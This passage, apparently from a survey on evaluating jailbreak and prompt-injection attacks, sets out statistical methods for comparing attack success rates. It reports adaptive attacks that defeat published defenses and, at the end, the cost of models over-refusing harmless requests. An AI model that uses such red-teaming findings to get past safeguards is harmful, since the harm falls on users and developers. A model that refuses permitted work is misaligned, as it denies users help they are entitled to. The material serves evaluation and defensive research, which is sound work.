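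People who know the subject then need to review the requests against a written policy. They can check whether a typical compliant answer to each request would break a specific rule, as Chouldechova and colleagues did, and publish their reasons. Without this step, researchers who reuse a test set also adopt its creators' definition of harm, as *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) points out. For comparisons between developers, Beyer and colleagues recommend keeping only requests that most or all developers would consider harmful. As an example of requests that developers may disagree about, they cite AdvBench's questions about drugs that are legal in some places.

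*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) shows that some of this checking is practical. It discarded prompts whose wording overlapped too much with others, then had people review the rest. The reviewers judged the intent valid in all the malicious prompts and 97.8% of the ambiguous ones. A check for overlapping words can miss differently worded requests for the same thing, so reviewers also need to look for those.

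Finally, researchers have to keep some requests out of development. Beyer and colleagues call for fixed development and test portions, so that everyone tunes on one and reports results on the other. A random split would not be enough for a repetitive set like AdvBench, because both halves would almost certainly contain some of its 24 bomb requests. Putting all requests for the same goal in the same half avoids this.

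Publishing the test half lets other researchers check it, but also lets developers train on it. Keeping it private helps only for a while, since testing a commercial model means sending the requests to its developer. Anyone comparing models over several years will therefore need a supply of new requests, written and reviewed under the same rules as the old ones.

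## What statistics are needed to say that one attack beats another?

Even a carefully reviewed set of requests is only a sample. If one attack succeeds on 32 of 50 requests and another succeeds on 40, the second may be stronger, or the difference may be due to chance. Results can vary with the choice of requests, the attack's random choices, and the target model's random choice of words. They can also vary if the judge doesn't always give the same verdict on the same response.

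Write *p*ᵢ for the probability that a complete run of the attack breaks request *i*. If a researcher draws *n* requests at random and makes *R* independent runs on each, the variance of the measured rate is

$$
\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{ASR})=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{nR}
$$

The term containing *R* covers the randomness of the attack and the target, and the other term covers the choice of requests. Suppose the attack succeeds in 80% of runs on half of all requests and in 20% of runs on the other half. With 50 requests and one run per request, the standard deviation of the measured rate is 7.1 percentage points. Ten runs per request reduce it to 4.6 points and unlimited runs to 4.2, so reducing it further would require more requests.

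A researcher who only wants to know which attack succeeds on more of these 50 requests can ignore the term for the choice of requests. A researcher making a claim about harmful requests in general needs to include both terms.

Beyer and colleagues show that measured success rates have wide uncertainty on test sets of typical size. If an attack breaks 75 of 150 requests, a 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 42% to 58%. They found that key results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues at a leading AI company would have been inconclusive on public test sets alone.

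They also write that random sampling by the target adds further noise. If every request gets one independent run, the interval already accounts for this noise, because the variance between requests and the variance from sampling add up to the variance it assumes. Chance does add further noise when the same random factor affects many requests. Zeng and colleagues, for example, trained one rewriting model and used it on every request, so a favorable training run could have raised all the results together. Testing more requests would not average this out, so the researcher would have to train the attack again several times.

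### The fuzzing toolkit

Klees and colleagues based much of their statistical advice on *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Tests for Assessing Randomized Algorithms* (Arcuri and Briand, 2012), a guide for software engineers. The basic method is to run each program many times and compare the two sets of results with a significance test. The test produces a *p*-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the programs were equally good, not the probability that they are equally good.

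On the video program FFmpeg, for example, the median over 30 runs was 382.5 crashes for AFL and 369.5 for AFLFast, with a *p*-value of 0.38. Two equally good fuzzers could easily differ by this much by chance.

Ranking by the mean is unreliable because a few extreme runs can change it. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) compared eight fuzzers on programs with artificial bugs. On a version of the database program SQLite, Honggfuzz had the highest median coverage, but AFL had the highest mean coverage.

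The Mann-Whitney U test avoids this choice by using only the order of the results. Take every possible pair of one run from fuzzer A and one from fuzzer B. U is the number of pairs in which A did better, with ties counting as half. Dividing by the number of pairs gives the Vargha-Delaney effect size:

$$
\hat A_{12}=\frac{U}{r_A\,r_B}
$$

Here *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of runs. The effect size estimates how often a random run of A would beat a random run of B. A value of 0.5 means that neither fuzzer tends to win, and by convention 0.56 is a small effect, 0.64 a medium one and 0.71 a large one.

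An effect size is necessary because a statistically significant difference can be tiny. When Klees and colleagues ran both fuzzers on objdump, starting from a small valid file, AFLFast found a median of six crashes and AFL found five (*p* < 0.01). The Vargha-Delaney effect size measures how consistently one fuzzer beats the other, not by how much. It equals 1 whenever every run of one fuzzer finds more crashes than every run of the other, whether the difference is one crash or a thousand. Researchers therefore also need to report the difference in the original units.

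### Why three runs are too few

In *SoK*, Schloegel and colleagues give an example in which one fuzzer covers 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 branches in three runs, and another covers 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. The second is obviously better, yet the Mann-Whitney test does not find a significant difference.

The reason is a matter of counting. If the fuzzers were equally good, any three of the six results would be equally likely to belong to the first one. There are 20 ways to choose three results from six. In one of them the first fuzzer gets the three lowest results, and in one it gets the three highest. Complete separation in either direction therefore happens by luck 2 times in 20, or 10% of the time. With *r* runs per side, the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is

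$$
p_{\min}=2\Big/\binom{2r}{r}
$$

| Runs per side | Ways to divide the results | Smallest two-sided *p*-value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

Four runs are enough for significance only if the results separate completely, which is why Schloegel and colleagues recommend ten or more.

Other tests do not solve the problem. A *t*-test on the six coverage results gives a *p*-value of about 4 in a billion, but it assumes that results follow a bell curve, and three runs are too few to check that. Klees and colleagues also mention permutation tests, which shuffle the labels "A" and "B" among the results and count how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one. With three runs per side, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the minimum *p*-value is again 0.10.

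The bootstrap, another option they mention, draws new samples with replacement from the measured results and recalculates the difference each time. The middle 95% of these differences form a confidence interval. In the coverage example, every bootstrap sample puts the second fuzzer ahead, so the interval excludes zero. This isn't conclusive, because two identical fuzzers would produce equally clean separation in a tenth of experiments. The bootstrap works well only when the original sample is large enough to represent the variation between runs.

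### A faulty implementation

Bundt and colleagues warned that many fuzzing researchers had calculated the Mann-Whitney test with SciPy, a popular Python library whose version of the test was "badly broken" for small samples. SciPy approximated the *p*-value with a bell curve even when there were fewer than 20 runs. Bundt and colleagues used the statistics language R instead.

SciPy's developers have largely fixed this. Since version 1.7.0, announced in June 2021, the function has returned exact *p*-values by default for small samples without ties, according to the release notes. Bundt and colleagues presented their paper at a conference that month, so their warning was soon out of date for anyone who updated.

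Older results may still be wrong, partly for a reason that Bundt and colleagues do not mention. According to the documentation for SciPy 1.5.1, the function returned half the two-sided *p*-value by default. For three runs per side with complete separation, the exact two-sided value is 0.10. The bell curve approximation gives 0.081, so the default returned 0.040. A researcher who mistook that for a two-sided *p*-value would have reported a significant result from an experiment too small to produce one.

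Ties also remain a problem for jailbreak researchers, because two runs on the same 50 requests can easily both break 32 of them. The default exact method does not cover samples with ties, but a permutation test that goes through every assignment of the labels handles them exactly.

### Yes-or-no results

The Mann-Whitney test suits counts of crashes or branches, but a jailbreak attack on a given request either succeeds within the budget or fails. For binary results like these, Arcuri and Briand recommend Fisher's exact test, with the odds ratio as the effect size.

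Paaßen and colleagues built both sets of tools into SENF (Statistical Evaluation of Fuzzers), the framework they used to compare eight fuzzers and variants. For each program, SENF tests every pair of fuzzers and ranks them by the results, then averages the ranks over all programs. Users can compare either how quickly each fuzzer found a bug or only whether it found the bug in time.

The choice affected the ranking. AFL++ came third when SENF compared speed, but fell slightly behind three more of the eight fuzzers when SENF compared only whether each one found the bug. It came seventh when fuzzers were ranked by average number of bugs found, without a statistical test. Paaßen and colleagues attribute the difference between the speed ranking and the ranking by averages to statistically insignificant results. Ignoring speed probably explains part of the difference, since AFL++ also dropped when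 SENF's statistical tests ignored speed.

Jailbreak researchers also have to choose between measuring success within a budget and measuring the number of attempts needed to succeed. Fisher's test assumes two separate groups, such as 30 runs of one fuzzer and 30 of another, but two jailbreak attacks are usually tested on the same requests.

### Two attacks on the same 50 requests

Suppose attack A breaks 32 of 50 requests (64%) and attack B breaks 40 (80%), with one run each. A common way to show the uncertainty in each rate is the Wilson interval. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, use it in a study of six jailbreak defenses because simpler intervals work poorly for rates near 0 or 1. For a measured rate *p̂*, it is

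$$
\frac{n\hat p+\tfrac12 z^2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+\tfrac14 z^2}
$$

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The intervals are about 50% to 76% for A and 67% to 89% for B. They overlap, but that doesn't settle the question, because each interval describes one attack and the question is about the difference. Fisher's test gives a *p*-value of 0.12, but it ignores the fact that the attacks faced the same requests.

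McNemar's test uses that fact. Requests that both attacks broke, or that neither broke, do not help to decide which attack is better. The evidence comes from the requests on which they disagreed. If the attacks were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, like a fair coin. Write *b* for the number of requests that only A broke and *c* for the number that only B broke. When *b* is smaller than *c*, the exact two-sided *p*-value is

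$$
p=2\sum_{k=0}^{b}\binom{b+c}{k}\Big/2^{\,b+c}
$$

The published totals of 32 and 40 do not determine *b* and *c*. The table shows two of the possibilities.

| | 12 disagreements | 28 disagreements |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both attacks succeed | 30 | 22 |
| Only A succeeds | 2 | 10 |
| Only B succeeds | 10 | 18 |
| Neither succeeds | 8 | 0 |
| McNemar *p*-value | 0.039 | 0.185 |

In the left column, B broke 10 of the 12 requests that only one attack broke, a split that would be unusual for a fair coin. In the right column it broke 18 of 28, which would not be unusual. The rates are 64% and 80% in both columns, so a reader who sees only the rates cannot tell whether the difference is significant. Researchers need to publish which requests each attack broke, or at least the four counts in the table.

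When these are missing, readers can still work out the best and worst cases. The *p*-value is smallest when the weaker attack breaks nothing that the stronger one misses. A lead of *d* requests then gives

$$
p_{\min}=2^{\,1-d}
$$

If two attacks are each run once on the same test set, a lead of five requests or fewer can't be significant at the 5% level. The smallest possible p-value is 0.0625 for a lead of five and 0.031 for a lead of six.

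When Nguyen and colleagues reran persuasion and GCG, neither attack ever led the other by more than four of the 50 requests. None of the differences could therefore have been statistically significant, regardless of which requests each attack broke.

The totals in *Fair ASR* clearly support only the first half of the reversal. On 200 requests, TAP led Best-of-N by 34 requests after five calls, and the *p*-value for that lead is at most about 0.02, regardless of how many requests both attacks succeeded on. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by nine requests. The *p*-value for that lead could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.11, depending on the overlap, so the totals do not show whether it was more than luck.

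### How large is the difference?

A confidence interval for the difference shows more than a *p*-value. With shared requests, an approximate 95% interval is

$$
\frac{c-b}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}
$$

In the example, B leads by 16 points. With 12 disagreements, the interval for that lead runs from 3 to 29 points, and with 28 it runs from −4 to 36. The first result is significant, but its interval still includes leads too small to matter.

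The Vargha-Delaney measure adds nothing for yes-or-no results. Suppose B succeeds with probability *p*<sub>B</sub> and A with probability *p*<sub>A</sub>, and compare a random result of each. B wins outright if it succeeds and A fails. They tie if both succeed or both fail, and a tie counts as half. So

$$
\hat A_{12}=p_B(1-p_A)+\tfrac12\big[p_Ap_B+(1-p_A)(1-p_B)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p_B-p_A)
$$

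The Vargha-Delaney effect size for two attacks is 0.5 plus half the difference in their success rates. For rates of 80% and 64% it is 0.58, which is a small effect by the usual thresholds. A "large" effect of 0.71 would require a gap of 42 points. These labels are of little use here because a 16-point gap could matter a great deal to a developer.

The odds ratio can also hide the size of a difference. The odds of success are successes divided by failures, which gives 40/10 for B and 32/18 for A, and the odds ratio is 2.25. Going from a 1% success rate to 2% gives a similar odds ratio, 2.02. The difference in percentage points, reported with the two rates, is easier to interpret.

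### Many attempts on each request

Repeated attempts on one request are not independent evidence about requests in general. Suppose an attack makes 100 attempts on each of 50 requests, and 10% of the 5,000 attempts succeed. If all 5,000 results were independent, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) would be 0.4 percentage points. But if every attempt succeeds on five requests and fails on the other 45, there are only 50 independent results, and the standard error is 4.2 percentage points.

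In general, repeating *m* attempts on each request multiplies the variance of the naive calculation by

$$
1+(m-1)\rho
$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between attempts on the same request. It is 0 if all requests are equally easy and 1 if each breaks always or never. With 100 attempts and a correlation of 0.3, the 5,000 attempts are worth about 163 independent ones.

Resampling by request is a simple way to deal with this. A researcher draws 50 requests at random with replacement from the original 50, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each drawn request, the researcher includes all the attempts from both attacks. The researcher then recalculates the difference between the attacks, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. This also works for a best-of-*K* rate or any other summary. If a test set contains groups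 of near-duplicates, such as AdvBench's 24 requests about bombs, the researcher can draw whole groups instead.

Repeated measurements can easily make an interval too narrow. One defense that Pratap and colleagues tested deletes the end of a prompt and checks what remains. They ran it with three deletion lengths on the same prompts and models. In 283 of the resulting records, the defense classified every shortened version as unsafe, and 91 of those records were successful jailbreaks. The paper gives this 32% rate an interval of 27% to 38%. But the overall success rate was identical for all three lengths, which suggests that the three records for each prompt and model usually agreed. If they always did, there were only about 94 independent cases, and the interval would be roughly 24% to 42%. It could be even wider, since the same prompts also went to six models.

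### Attempts until the first success

A success rate at one budget doesn't measure how quickly an attack works. Researchers who want to compare speed must decide how to count requests on which the attack never succeeded. If 100 attempts on a request all fail, researchers know only that success takes more than 100. Leaving such requests out favors attacks that succeed only on easy ones, and recording them as 100 makes the average too low.

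Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they use survival analysis to solve it. The standard tool is the Kaplan-Meier curve. Write *r*ⱼ for the number of unbroken requests that the attack is still trying at attempt *j*, and *d*ⱼ for the number that break on that attempt. The estimated share of requests that survive *t* attempts is

$$
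\hat S(t)=\prod_{j=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{r_j}\right)
$$

If every request gets the full budget unless it breaks, this curve is the success-budget curve upside down. It becomes useful when some requests stop early for other reasons. Suppose that out of ten requests, two break on the first attempt, an outage cuts off two after the fifth, three break on the 20th, and three survive all 100. The surviving share falls to 8/10 after the first attempt. Six requests remain at the 20th attempt and half of them break, which halves the share to 4/10 and gives an estimated success rate of 60%. Counting the two interrupted requests as failures would give 50%.

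The estimate assumes that interruptions are unrelated to how difficult the requests are. This is probably true of outages. But if a provider blocks accounts after many refusals, the interrupted requests would tend to be the hard ones, and the estimated success rate would be too high.

Survival analysts often compare two curves with the log-rank test. At each attempt number, the test compares one attack's successes with the number expected if both attacks were equally good, then adds up the differences. It works poorly when the curves cross, as the TAP and Best-of-N curves did, because an early lead and a later deficit can cancel out. The standard version also treats the two attacks' requests as separate groups.

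An easier option is to compare the attacks' average target calls, the measure from *Fair ASR* that equals the area above the success-budget curve. Survival analysts call this average a restricted mean because it counts attempts only up to the budget. It is defined even when an attack never succeeds on some requests, whereas the median number of attempts is undefined if the attack succeeds on fewer than half. Resampling by request gives a confidence interval for the difference between the two averages.

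Klees and colleagues considered a similar measure for fuzzing, the area under the curve of crashes over time. A fuzzer that finds one crash per second for five seconds scores 12.5, while one that finds all five crashes in the last second scores 2.5. They warned that the measure could favor a fuzzer that finds five crashes steadily over one that finds ten late, so they saw it as an addition to the full curve, not as a replacement.

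Some survival models include a share of cases in which the event never happens. If *π* is the share of requests that can't break, and *S*₀ is the survival curve of the others, then

$$
S(t)=\pi+(1-\pi)S_0(t)
$$

A researcher can estimate *π* with some confidence only if the curve flattens well before the budget runs out.

### Many comparisons

A paper that compares every pair of eight attacks makes 28 comparisons. If all eight were equally good, an average of 1.4 comparisons would come out significant at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false positive would be 76% if the comparisons were independent. They aren't, since each attack appears in seven of them, but the risk is still large.

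The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.0018 for 28 comparisons. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against any false positive. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/28, the next smallest with 0.05/27, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. Researchers can also make fewer comparisons. Someone introducing a new attack may need to test it only against the seven older ones, which makes the initial threshold 0.007. The *p*-value of 0.039 in the worked example would still be too high.

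Pratap and colleagues tested five of their defenses on six models, for 30 combinations, and did not correct for the number of comparisons. They describe the 11 combinations in which the success rate rose, but do not present them as 11 significant findings. In the largest rise, a defense that scrambles characters increased the success rate on the model Phi-4 from 24% to 38% of 100 prompts. Their tests treat the prompts as two separate groups. Such a test gives a *p*-value of 0.03 for this rise, far above the threshold of 0.0017 after correcting for 30 comparisons. Both rates come from the same prompts, so McNemar's test, which compares paired results, might give a much smaller value. That value would fall below the corrected threshold if at most two prompts had worked without the defense and failed with it.

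Stricter thresholds also hide real differences. When Paaßen and colleagues lowered SENF's threshold from 0.05 to 0.0005, AFL++ fell from a clear third place to about the same level as AFL.

Researchers also make multiple comparisons when they try several budgets, judges or subsets of requests and report the one with the largest lead. They can avoid this by choosing the main comparison before they see the results.

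### How many requests are enough?

The number of requests needed depends on how often the attacks disagree. Let *d* be the true difference in success rates and *ψ* the share of requests on which only one attack succeeds. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, McNemar's test needs approximately

$$
n=\frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-d^2}\big)^2}{d^2}
$$

For a difference of 10 points, this gives the following numbers.

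| Share of requests with disagreement | Requests needed |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 77 |
| 20% | 155 |
| 30% | 234 |
| 50% | 391 |

The top row is the best case, in which the stronger attack succeeds on every request that the weaker one does, and on others too. If the attacks were tested on separate sets of requests and had success rates of 50% and 60%, each would need nearly 400 requests.

JailbreakBench, with 100 harmful requests, is too small to detect most 10-point differences reliably. HarmBench's 400 requests are enough for a single planned comparison, but not always after correcting for multiple comparisons. The popular 50-request subset of AdvBench can reliably detect only differences of about 21 points or more, if the attacks disagree on 30% of requests. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of requests needed, so detecting a 5-point difference at the same level of disagreement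 would take about 940.

Repeated runs can reduce these numbers when many disagreements come from luck. Averaging over ten runs makes B's advantage much easier to see if B is slightly better than A on every request, but more runs help little if B is far better on some requests and worse on others.

### Errors that a significance test cannot repair

All these calculations account only for chance, so a large experiment can produce a very small *p*-value for a difference unrelated to the attacks' strength. Suppose two identical attacks have a 5% chance of success on every attempt, but a researcher gives one 10 attempts per request and the other 20. Their expected success rates are 40% and 64%. With 100 separate requests for each attack, the *p*-value would typically be about 0.0007.

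Default settings can produce gaps in effort that are just as misleading. Beyer and colleagues calculate that, for each request, GCG normally uses 256,000 forward passes, which each calculate a model's output once, and 500 backward passes, which compute gradients. PAIR uses up to about 60,000 forward passes, not counting its judge. A test of their success rates at these settings therefore compares the budgets as well as the attacks.

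A judge that makes different errors on different attacks or models causes the same problem. In the earlier example from Chouldechova and colleagues, such a judge produced measured rates of 46% and 60% for two equally safe models. With 1,000 requests per model, that false difference would have a *p*-value below one in a billion.

Small choices in the setup can shift results by similar amounts. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of the surrounding code, each of which a careful researcher might have used. The success rate was 85% with one standard conversation template and 77% with another. Storing the model's numbers less precisely lowered the 77% to 71%, and leaving out the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, lowered it to 47%. If two teams test different attacks, each in its own setup, no statistical test on their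 results can separate the effect of the attack from that of the code. Running both attacks in the same setup avoids this problem, and repeating the comparison in a second reasonable setup shows whether the ranking depends on the setup.

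## What does a low success rate show about a defense?

Researchers comparing two attacks only need to measure how well those two work. Testing a defense is harder, because its developers want to know whether it will stop attacks that nobody has tried yet. The defense might be extra safety training, a filter that checks prompts or responses, or added instructions to the model.

If 𝒜 is the set of all attacks that someone with a given budget could carry out, the developers want to know the success rate of the strongest one. Any single attack *a* gives only a lower bound:

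$$
\mathrm{ASR}(a)\le\max_{a'\in\mathcal{A}}\mathrm{ASR}(a')
$$

A high success rate shows that a defense is weak, provided the judge was right about the successes. A low rate could mean that the defense is strong or that the attack is weak. Averaging over several attacks doesn't settle which. If nine attacks never succeed and a tenth always does, the average is 10%, but an attacker who finds the tenth will succeed every time.

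### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Many developers test a defense on a fixed list of known attack prompts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 published defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads). The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The team tuned its attacks to each defense and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, and the team checked the successes by hand.

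For example, MetaSecAlign trains a model on examples of attacks. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%, but an adaptive attack reached 96%. Two of the lower rates were 71% against PIGuard, a filter, and 76% against MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its actions. The rate against MELON rose to 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

These figures can't be used to rank the defenses, because the team used different benchmarks and chose whichever attack it expected to work best on each defense. They also don't show how much effort each defense added for attackers, which Ehghaghi and colleagues measure with compute to 50% risk. Ehghaghi and colleagues see added effort as protection in itself, but Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense is not truly secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. Which view is right depends on the threat model,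 because a day of computing might deter a curious teenager but not a criminal group.

Even an adaptive attack gives only a lower bound on how often a defense can be broken. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on a small Qwen model. The highest success rate against each defense averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defenses that had looked strongest, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, well below the rates that Nasr and colleagues found. The two teams used different models, but the attacks by Nasr and colleagues may also have been stronger.

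Adapting an attack seems to help most where fixed attacks do worst. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adapting the attack raised the success rate on one web agent from 15.9% to 80.6% against a defense called SnapGuard, but only from 70.4% to 74.1% against another called DeAction. This is partly because a rate of 70% has less room to rise. But the pattern also means that the low rates developers are most likely to advertise can be the least reliable.

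Some of the gain from an adaptive attack may come from making more attempts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests web agents on 1,024 tasks, first with one fixed injection per task and then with up to 64 attempts, revising the injection along the way. The last column of the table shows the highest success rate to expect from 64 independent repetitions of the original injection. This rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>64</sup>, where *p* is the single-attempt success rate, and it would be reached if every task were equally easy to attack.

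| Target model | Original injection | Up to 64 adapted attempts | Most from repetition alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 85% |

Revising the injections clearly helped against GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5, and would have even if their original rates were twice as high. For Sonnet 5, repetition alone could explain the whole increase. The fixed test also ranked the models misleadingly. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate against the original injections, but attackers with 64 attempts broke it more than twice as often as Sonnet 5.

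An attack can also be adaptive without being stronger. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests Progent, a defense that restricts an agent's actions from outside the model. Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handwritten adaptive attack against it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The better lower bound on the best attack's success rate is therefore 4.2%. The paper calls the contrast with defenses inside the model "suggestive, not conclusive", which seems right because it tested only one adaptive attack.

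Automated attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to the defense. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defense against prompt injection, tried an adaptive attack tool, but the tool received no reward in most of the tests and so had nothing to learn from. The paper left these runs out of its results because a failed search is not evidence of robustness.

Some defenses come with a mathematical proof, which can rule out attacks nobody has tried, but only if its assumptions hold. The proof for Erase-and-Check, which deletes the end of a prompt piece by piece and checks what remains, covers attacks that add a short suffix to a harmful request. A role-play prompt has no suffix to delete, so the proof doesn't apply. Pratap and colleagues tested role-play prompts from public sources on several defenses. A filter that looks for statistically unusual text detected none of the attacks in 3,000 records,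 because the prompts read like ordinary English.

### What zero successes allow

Even for a single attack, a measured rate of zero doesn't mean a true rate of zero. If an attack has a true success rate of *p*, it fails on all of *n* independent requests with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest *p* for which this probability is at least 5% is

$$
p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}
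$$

By the rule of three, an attack with no successes on 50 requests could have a true success rate as high as about 6%, or about 1% if it had none on 300. Near-duplicate requests would make these upper limits too low.

If a researcher instead sends one request 300 times and the model always refuses, the limit applies to the chance of success per attempt with that request. That chance could still be 1%, since a 1% chance would produce 300 refusals in a row about 5% of the time. An attacker with 100 attempts would then have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The test provides no information about other requests.

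Spreading the same 300 attempts over more requests doesn't lower that figure. If a researcher makes one attempt on each of 300 requests and none succeeds, the average chance per attempt could still be 1%, so the best-of-100 rate could be 63%. A hundred failed attempts on each of three requests give the same limit. To lower the limit to 1% without assuming anything about how difficulty varies, the researcher would need 100 failed attempts on each of 300 requests, or 30,000 attempts.

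*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of nine defense configurations against an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model, revising its prompts over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only an output filter, which uses ordinary program code to check each response before the user sees it, succeeded, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

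The rule of three would put the upper limit at 0.02% per attack, but the attacks were not independent, because the attacker learned from earlier ones. The filter's design is a better reason for confidence, since the filter is ordinary code and nobody can persuade it to ignore its rules. But the filter works because the developer knows which secrets to look for. Developers can't block harmful answers to a jailbreak in the same way, because those answers can take countless forms.

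### How fuzzing researchers estimate what they have missed

A tester who runs a fuzzer for a week without finding a bug also has to decide what this shows. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a solution from ecology. Ecologists who collect insects in a rainforest can't count the species they haven't seen, but they can estimate how likely the next insect is to belong to a new one. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect, and the path it takes through the program corresponds to its species. If *f*₁ is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken and *n* is the number of inputs, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is

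$$
\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}
$$

This is because any input could have come last, and its path would then have been new only if no other input took it. The share of inputs whose path no other input took is *f*₁/*n*. If there are 20 such inputs out of a million, the next input has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of taking a new path.

The residual risk is the chance that the next input triggers an undiscovered bug. It can't exceed the chance that the next input reveals something new, because a new bug is itself something new. Böhme tested the approach on six programs with AFL and found that the estimates were reasonably accurate.

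Later work found that these estimates could be too low or too high. Because AFL uses feedback from earlier inputs, its chance of finding a particular bug rises over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for fuzzers without such feedback substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who trusted them might end a run that needed to be orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

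Overestimates happen when researchers count pieces of code instead of whole paths, because one input can reach many new pieces at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the 100th input enters a rarely visited part of a program. The number of pieces that only one input has reached jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 inputs gives 10.21, an impossible probability. They instead count the inputs that reached at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's.

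Even an accurate estimate applies only to attackers like the tester. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. Other attackers may find what the tester missed. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a case from December 2024, when a security researcher reported 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media program that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been fuzzing for years.

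Using more machines for fuzzing brings diminishing returns. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, studied fuzzing runs on almost 300 programs. Twice as many machines find the known bugs in half the time, but each new bug takes exponentially more machines. In their illustration, a company finds nothing in a month on 25,000 machines, then finds five bugs on 100 times as many. After the company fixes these, an attacker with 100 times as many machines as that would find at most about five more. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by speeding up recorded runs, so finding bugs in practice would probably take more machines than they estimate.

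These assumptions fit some jailbreak attacks better than others. Best-of-N makes fresh random changes on each attempt, so its attempts on a given request are close to the independent samples Good-Turing requires. Attacks that learn from refusals are more like AFL. Xu and colleagues model this kind of search as a chain in which each input depends on what came before, so early attempts can be poor predictors of later ones.

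Researchers would also need to decide what counts as a species. Suppose they sort 1,000 successful jailbreaks by technique, and eight techniques appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate is then a 0.8% chance that the next success will use a new technique. That estimate depends on how finely they divide the techniques, whereas in fuzzing a computer can record a program's path exactly. If no jailbreak has succeeded, there are no techniques to count, and refusals don't show progress the way code coverage does.

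The assumption that attackers are no better than testers is the hardest to justify. On a selected set of defenses and scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a red-teaming competition succeeded on every one. Automated testing can therefore produce a low success rate while missing attacks that people find. The comparison doesn't show that a typical person beats the search, because the competition had more than 500 participants and a success by any of them counted. SABER's extrapolation doesn't account for better attacks either, because it predicts only how the same attack would do with more attempts.

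Fuzzing takes exponentially more work to keep finding new bugs, and something similar may hold for jailbreaking, since copying a published jailbreak is much easier than inventing one. But this is less reassuring for a developer if a single universal jailbreak works on almost every request, because an attacker who has found one doesn't need another until the developer blocks the first.

### The cost to harmless use

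A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, but nobody can use it. Developers therefore need to report how often a defense blocks harmless requests and how much it reduces the model's ability to do ordinary work.

Harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, so wrongly blocking even a small share of them can affect many people. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 900 harmful ones and 19,980 harmless ones, or about 22 harmless requests for each harmful one. Developers can often lower the attack success rate by making a filter stricter, so a fair comparison of two filters sets both to block the same share of harmless requests.

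A model can do better than others on one kind of error and worse on the other. Anthropic reported that, in its cyber-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. In September 2026, it reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

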